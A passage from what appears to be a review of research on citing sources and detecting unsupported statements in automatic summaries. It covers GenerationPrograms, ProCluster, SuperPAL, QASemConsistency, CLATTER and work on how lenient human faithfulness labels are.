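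Citing full sentences may be a reasonable compromise, especially if the model writes only from those sentences. *GenerationPrograms* (2025), by Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, including Dagan, takes this approach. A language model first writes a short program of operations on numbered source sentences, such as paraphrasing one or fusing two. For an answer about religion in public schools, one line of the program fuses a sentence about religion and science with a sentence about mathematics and Islam. A separate call to the model then carries out each operation. The call includes only the sentences involved and a brief instruction, so the model can't pick up stray details from the rest of the article. The sentences used in each operation then become the citation for its output.

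Wan and colleagues tested the method on SPARK's summarization topics. Their score, attribution F1, combines how fully the citations support the text with how many of the citations are relevant. With sentence citations, the method scored 90.0 and ALCE scored 55.2. With document citations, the scores were 94.4 and 63.8. The method's summaries were about as similar to the human ones as ALCE's were. Some of the improvement comes from citing every sentence, since ALCE left about a third of its sentences uncited in the sentence-level test. The scores come from an automatic judge, which agreed with two human reviewers 78.1 percent of the time when they checked 50 of its decisions.

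The method can also look for the sources of an existing text by writing a program that would produce something similar. On answers whose source sentences people had marked, it reached an F1 of 47.4, compared with 7.8 for asking the model directly to name the sentences. That is a large improvement, but the score also shows that recovering sources afterwards is much harder than tracking them while writing.

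Evidence from outside Dagan's group supports the same conclusion. *Where did you get that?* (2025), by B, Conroy and colleagues, reports 2023 experiments on summaries for intelligence and security analysts, who cannot report anything without knowing its source. GPT-3.5 wrote one set of summaries directly from the documents. For the other set, a program first extracted the most important sentences and GPT-3.5 only paraphrased them. A search program then offered three source sentences as support for each summary sentence, and analysts judged them.

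The paraphrased summaries had full support more often than the direct summaries on all three kinds of text: newswire, reports on cyber threats, and posts and news about disasters. On newswire, the analysts judged that the paraphrased summaries contradicted the offered sentences in 5.6 percent of cases, compared with 13.3 percent for the direct summaries. But finding support was much easier for the paraphrased summaries, because the search program only had to choose three sentences from an extract of typically about five.

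Several of the contradictions that B and colleagues found arose because the search program had matched a correct statement with an article from a different date, when the facts were different. Others were real errors that would be hard to notice without the source. In one article, a widow had been married to an alleged gunman for almost ten years, but in the summary she had known him for that long.

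The most recent human comparison suggests that citations can be shorter without giving claims less support. *Attributable by Construction* compares CAMS, which cites a source span for each separate claim, with Attribute First and a system that cites longer passages. Three annotators judged 255 claims from each system without knowing which system had produced them. Checking a claim took 31 seconds with passages, 14 with Attribute First's spans and 9 with CAMS. The annotators found full support for 89 percent of CAMS's claims, compared with 82 and 68 percent for the other two systems. Most of the time saved came from replacing passages with spans. CAMS may have saved the last five seconds by citing each claim separately, or just by giving annotators less to read, since it cited an average of 22 tokens per claim and Attribute First 34.

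## Can alignments reveal what the sources do not support?

Source links help readers check a statement, but someone must first suspect that it is wrong. The alignment group made its own attempt to find errors as part of its work on ProCluster, a summarizer it presented at a conference in 2022. Ernst, Caciularu and colleagues (2021) first described ProCluster in a preprint, *Proposition-Level Clustering for Multi-Document Summarization*. ProCluster keeps the source propositions behind each sentence it writes, so a person can check the sentence against those propositions alone.

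It works in five steps:

1. An extraction program cuts the source documents into propositions.
2. A classifier discards the propositions that are unlikely to belong in a summary.
3. SuperPAL scores every pair of the remaining propositions, and a standard clustering method groups the ones that match.
4. The program ranks the clusters by size, because a fact that many articles repeat is probably important. If two clusters are the same size, the one whose facts come earlier in an article goes first.
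5. A text generator called BART fuses each cluster into one sentence, until the summary reaches 100 words.

The result is a list of short sentences. It scored 41.5 in ROUGE-1 on TAC 2011 (TAC is the NIST series that followed DUC), while the best earlier program that wrote its own sentences scored 37.2.

### Checking a sentence against its cluster

Crowdworkers checked every sentence ProCluster wrote for two test sets, DUC 2004 and TAC 2011. They read only the sentence's cluster and decided whether the sentence was faithful to it. They accepted 80 percent of the sentences for DUC 2004 and 90 percent for TAC 2011. The work cost $240, or roughly 30 cents a sentence, given 94 topics and usually eight to ten sentences per summary. It was cheap because workers read a cluster of three to five short propositions, on average, instead of a topic's ten articles.

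One of the errors is in a summary about Cambodia. The cluster has three propositions about Hun Sen accusing the opposition leader Sam Rainsy of plotting to kill him, and one of them mentions that Rainsy took refuge in a U.N. office. BART wrote, "The U.N. accused him of being behind a plot against his life." The mistake is easy to see when reading the cluster. The sentence is even more misleading in the summary, where Hun Sen is the last man named before it, so "him" seems to refer to Hun Sen instead of Rainsy.

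But a sentence can be faithful to its cluster and still be wrong. The workers were instructed to assume that everything in a cluster describes the same event. If SuperPAL had grouped reports of two different arrests, one of a minister and one in Paris, the workers would have accepted a sentence saying that the minister was arrested in Paris. They could also accept extraction errors. If a cluster contained the garbled proposition in which a war-torn country pleads not guilty, a sentence repeating it would be faithful to the cluster. The workers also judged each sentence on its own, so they could not tell whether a reader of the summary would know who "him" was.

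In a separate check on a quarter of the clusters, workers decided whether each proposition mentioned the main fact of its cluster's sentence. On average, 89 percent of the propositions in a DUC cluster did, compared with 84 percent in a TAC cluster. Yet more of the TAC sentences were faithful, so a well-matched cluster does not guarantee a correct sentence. The workers were also told to ignore additional details, where many errors occur.

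For uses where invented content is unacceptable, Ernst and colleagues made a second version of ProCluster that copies one proposition from each cluster instead of fusing them. Its ROUGE-1 score was close to the fused version's on TAC, at 41.0, and the same on DUC, at 38.7. Fusing the propositions therefore introduced errors but barely improved ROUGE-1.

### What does a missing link mean?

ProCluster's sentences always come with links to the source. For a summary by any other program, a rough calculation suggests that if an aligner were used to flag every unlinked proposition as unsupported, most of the flags would be false alarms. The three main alignment papers do not test this use.

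In a hypothetical summary of 20 propositions, the sources support 18. SuperPAL's coverage on the 2021 test set was about 54 percent, so it would link about 10 of the 18 and leave 8 unlinked. If it also left the 2 unsupported propositions unlinked, flagging every unlinked proposition as unsupported would produce 10 flags, of which only 2 would be correct.

More generally, if u is the share of propositions that are unsupported and c is the coverage, the share of flags that are right is

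u / (u + (1 − u)(1 − c)).

The flags become less reliable as summaries improve. If half of the propositions were unsupported, about two in three flags would be correct. If only a tenth were unsupported, coverage would have to reach about 97 percent for four in five flags to be correct.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Every unsupported proposition goes unlinked. This is generous to SuperPAL, since about a third of its links on the test set didn't match a human link.
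- A link with badly placed boundaries counts as a miss, as it did in the 2021 evaluation. In practice a reader might still find the right passage through such a link, so there may be fewer than 8 real false alarms.
- Coverage on other summaries is the same as on the human-written ones in the test. Ernst and colleagues found that it varied a lot, from 40 percent on DUC to 60 percent on Multi-News, where the summaries stay closer to the wording of the articles. At those rates, between 16 and 22 percent of the flags would be right.

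Even the human alignments are incomplete. The 2021 test set has 238 summary propositions, but the published coverage percentages match whole numbers of propositions only if the total is 169 (SuperPAL's 54.44 percent is 92 out of 169). Apparently the other 69, or 29 percent, had no human link. The summary writers are unlikely to have invented that much. More likely, the crowdworkers missed links, as they did in the comparison with an expert.

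Other researchers have used the shortcut on smaller units. One of the baselines in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (2020) marks a word as hallucinated if an alignment program can't connect it to any word in the source. For *Bias in News Summarization* (2023), researchers used a program to match names and other entities in summaries with those in the source articles, then checked 140 pairs of texts by hand. The program had tagged 40 of the 315 summary entities as hallucinated, and 27 of those tags were right, even before the researchers added a further safeguard. But names are much easier to align than propositions, because they usually keep the same spelling.

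A missing alignment can also expose an error that a search for new words would not find. *Summary Explorer* (2021) presents a tool that aligns relations, such as who did what, between a summary and its source. In one of its case studies, the relation "she was arrested" had no match in the source. According to the summary, a woman named Bennett was arrested on $10,500 bail, but according to the article, she was released on that bail. This hand-picked example shows that the method can work, but not how often it does.

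Links from a summary to its source may help human checkers least when the summary is bad. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) gave people automatic links from parts of long summaries to relevant source sentences. The links were useful only when the summary was mostly correct or copied heavily from its source. This makes sense, because an invented statement has no supporting passage for the program to highlight.

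### Links without support

A link is also weaker evidence than it seems, because SuperPAL learned to match statements that do not entail each other. In one positive pair from its training data, the summary proposition says Congress overrode President Clinton's veto for "36 of 38" military construction projects. The document proposition says Clinton used his veto "to strike out 38 projects" worth $287 million. Both concern the same veto, but the document proposition does not mention the override.

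This label came from how the group built the training set. Pyramid evaluators had matched two shorter phrases about the veto itself. The extraction program then produced a longer span that included the override but still overlapped the original phrase enough to keep the positive label. In another positive pair, the summary describes the euro going into effect on January 1, 1999, while the document describes the mass printing of euro banknotes starting at the beginning of that year.

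An aligner trained on such pairs may link a false statement to a passage about the right event, giving the reader no warning that the statement is false. The sentence about the U.N. accusing Rainsy has nearly the same words as the propositions in its cluster, so the aligner could easily link it to them. ProCluster's text generator may also have learned to add unsupported details, because the group trained it by pairing each cluster with the reference-summary proposition that SuperPAL scored as most similar, whether or not the cluster supported every detail.

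SPARK's alignments can't show how well an aligner detects unsupported statements, either, because the reference summaries may be unfaithful, as Ernst and colleagues (2024) caution. If a summary's author had added something that was not in the articles, an annotator would have had to leave it unaligned, against instructions, or align it with a loosely related passage. A proper test requires statements that people have explicitly marked as unsupported.

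### Testing each statement for entailment

Dagan's group has also built such a test. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) introduced QASemConsistency, which splits a text into very small statements, written as question-answer pairs, and checks whether the source entails each one. "Mary bought a book yesterday" becomes "Who bought something? Mary", "What did someone buy? A book" and "When did someone buy something? Yesterday". Each pair covers one relation between a predicate and an argument, so it is smaller than a proposition in the alignment papers, which includes all of the predicate's arguments.

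Checking small question-answer pairs helps to locate an error. One source article is about a man in Swansea who had measles when he died, although an examination could not establish whether measles had killed him. A summary described him as "a man who died of measles". Judged as a whole, this description is unsupported. QASemConsistency splits it into "Who died? A man", which the article supports, and "How someone died? from measles", which it does not. For 27 percent of the predicates in the data, some pairs were supported and others were not.

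People annotated the pairs in two steps. They first checked whether the source mentioned or implied each answer. If it did not, every pair with that answer counted as unsupported, as in the missing-link shortcut, except that a person did the search. They then judged whether the source entailed each remaining pair, using common knowledge where necessary. For example, a report that boiling water spilled on Max's hand supports the statement that the water was hotter than 80 degrees Celsius.

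Three workers judged each of 3,098 pairs. The table shows their agreement, as a kappa out of 1, and the balanced accuracy of two automatic judges on half of the data. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported pairs that a judge accepts and the share of unsupported pairs that it rejects. Guessing would score 50.

| Type of text | Pairs | Human agreement | GPT-4o | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
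| News summaries | 693 | 0.72 | 75.7 | 70.4 |
| Biographies | 1,109 | 0.78 | 82.4 | 78.0 |
| Answers from AI search engines | 1,296 | 0.67 | 79.2 | 76.3 |

The agreement is good for this kind of work. When annotators had marked unsupported words in the same news summaries instead, their kappa was 0.35. MiniCheck, a specialized entailment model with 770 million parameters, did well for its size. It is small enough to run on every sentence of a long text with little compute.

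Models with these detection scores would still raise many false alarms in a mostly faithful summary. If GPT-4o's score of 75.7 percent holds equally for supported and unsupported statements, it would flag about 1.5 of the 2 unsupported statements in the earlier example and about 4.4 of the 18 supported ones. Only about a quarter of its flags would be right. That is slightly better than the estimate for SuperPAL, and there would be about 6 flags to check instead of 10. GPT-4o is a 2024 model and newer ones would probably do better, but even an accurate model raises many false alarms when errors are rare.

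The method doesn't split off adjectives, so if a summary wrongly calls John's red car blue, it counts the whole phrase "John's blue car" as the error. It also ignores relations between events. Swapping the two halves of "John missed the train and arrived late" reverses cause and effect but leaves the pairs unchanged.

In *CLATTER*, the group (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) combined entailment with an explicit search for evidence. They instructed language models to split a claim into sub-claims and look through the source for evidence for or against each one. A sub-claim with no evidence counts as neutral, and a single neutral or contradicted sub-claim makes the whole claim unsupported. In their example, the source supports that charity can be wrong when it perpetuates dependency but doesn't mention charity with the wrong intentions, so a claim that combines the two is unsupported.

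The instructions raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by an average of 3.8 percentage points over simply asking whether the source supported the claim. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 81.6 percent on summaries and 86.8 percent on answers to questions. Splitting the claims alone did little to improve accuracy. The clearest benefit came when the models also had to find evidence, which brought the average gain across eight models to 2.3 points in a smaller experiment.

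Eliav and colleagues also read a small sample of two models' reasoning. With the instructions, the models found the right evidence, or correctly found none, for 97 to 98 percent of sub-claims, compared with 68 to 72 percent without them. When the search is that thorough, a missing link is much stronger evidence that the sources don't support a sub-claim. However, the accuracy scores combine false alarms with missed errors, so they don't show how often a flag was right.

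### Are the human labels strict enough?

Many tests of automatic judges compare them with human labels, some of which may be too lenient. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou investigated whether human labels follow this rule in *Averaging Bias* (2026). They had five language models mark each sentence of a summary as 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful), then combined the marks by taking either the minimum, which follows the rule, or the mean, which gives partial credit. A three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67.

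The mean correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did for all five models on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. Mistakes by the models could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes a minimum from 1 to 0 but barely changes a mean. The models disagreed with a human annotator on 10 to 29 percent of sentences. Zhang and colleagues calculated how much model error would still leave the comparison valid on each benchmark, and all five models were within that limit.

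The two benchmarks with the clearest results have weaknesses, though. In HaluEval, the "faithful" summaries are the original reference summaries and the others are altered versions, so the labels aren't based on anyone's judgment of the text. In AggreFact-Other, more than half of the sampled sentences were fragments or otherwise unclear. Only 4 percent of the sampled summaries mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences, and the minimum and the mean can differ only on mixed summaries.

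HaluEval provides evidence for the caution about reference summaries. In 14 percent of its "faithful" summaries, all five models flagged at least one sentence. An annotator reviewed 27 of the flagged sentences and found 24 unfaithful. Some of the 24 were probably scraps of website text rather than false reporting, since such scraps were common in this benchmark.

A second experiment offers better evidence of leniency because people had labelled individual sentences. Zhang and colleagues split more than 10,000 of these sentences into about five sub-claims each and repeated the comparison. The mean correlated better with the human labels in all ten combinations of model and dataset. They then reviewed 20 sentences that people had accepted but in which all five models had flagged a sub-claim. Nine contained real errors. One gave the wrong number for a city resolution, and another described a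 vote as unanimous when the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". These nine show that people accept sentences with small errors, but the other 11 were not confirmed errors, so the models' false alarms may also explain part of the correlation result.

Cattan and colleagues found the same kind of leniency in 2024. Their workers found unsupported pairs in 10 of 74 news summaries that earlier annotators had passed as fully supported. On review, 7 of the 10 contained errors, 2 were debatable, and the new workers were wrong about 1. In one of the seven, the United States suspends talks "to broker" a ceasefire in Syria, but in the source the talks were meant to sustain one.

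When human annotators label summaries leniently, a strict detector can be marked wrong for flagging a real error. TofuEval, the source of the summaries in the *CLATTER* tests, is also one of the two datasets in the sub-claim experiment. All four models without built-in reasoning became less accurate on TofuEval when they followed the strict rule, by 0.4 to 7.2 points, although they improved on the other two datasets in the *CLATTER* tests. Some of their supposed mistakes may have been correct detections of errors that the annotators had let through.

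People seem to agree more when they judge smaller units. Krishna and colleagues had three people rate whole summaries and three judge the same summaries clause by clause. The average spread between the three scores fell from 14.0 to 7.8 on a 100-point scale, partly because an average of many yes-or-no judgments varies less than a single rating. They also found that judging a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as judging all of them. This saves money when comparing summarizers, but it leaves half of each summary unchecked.
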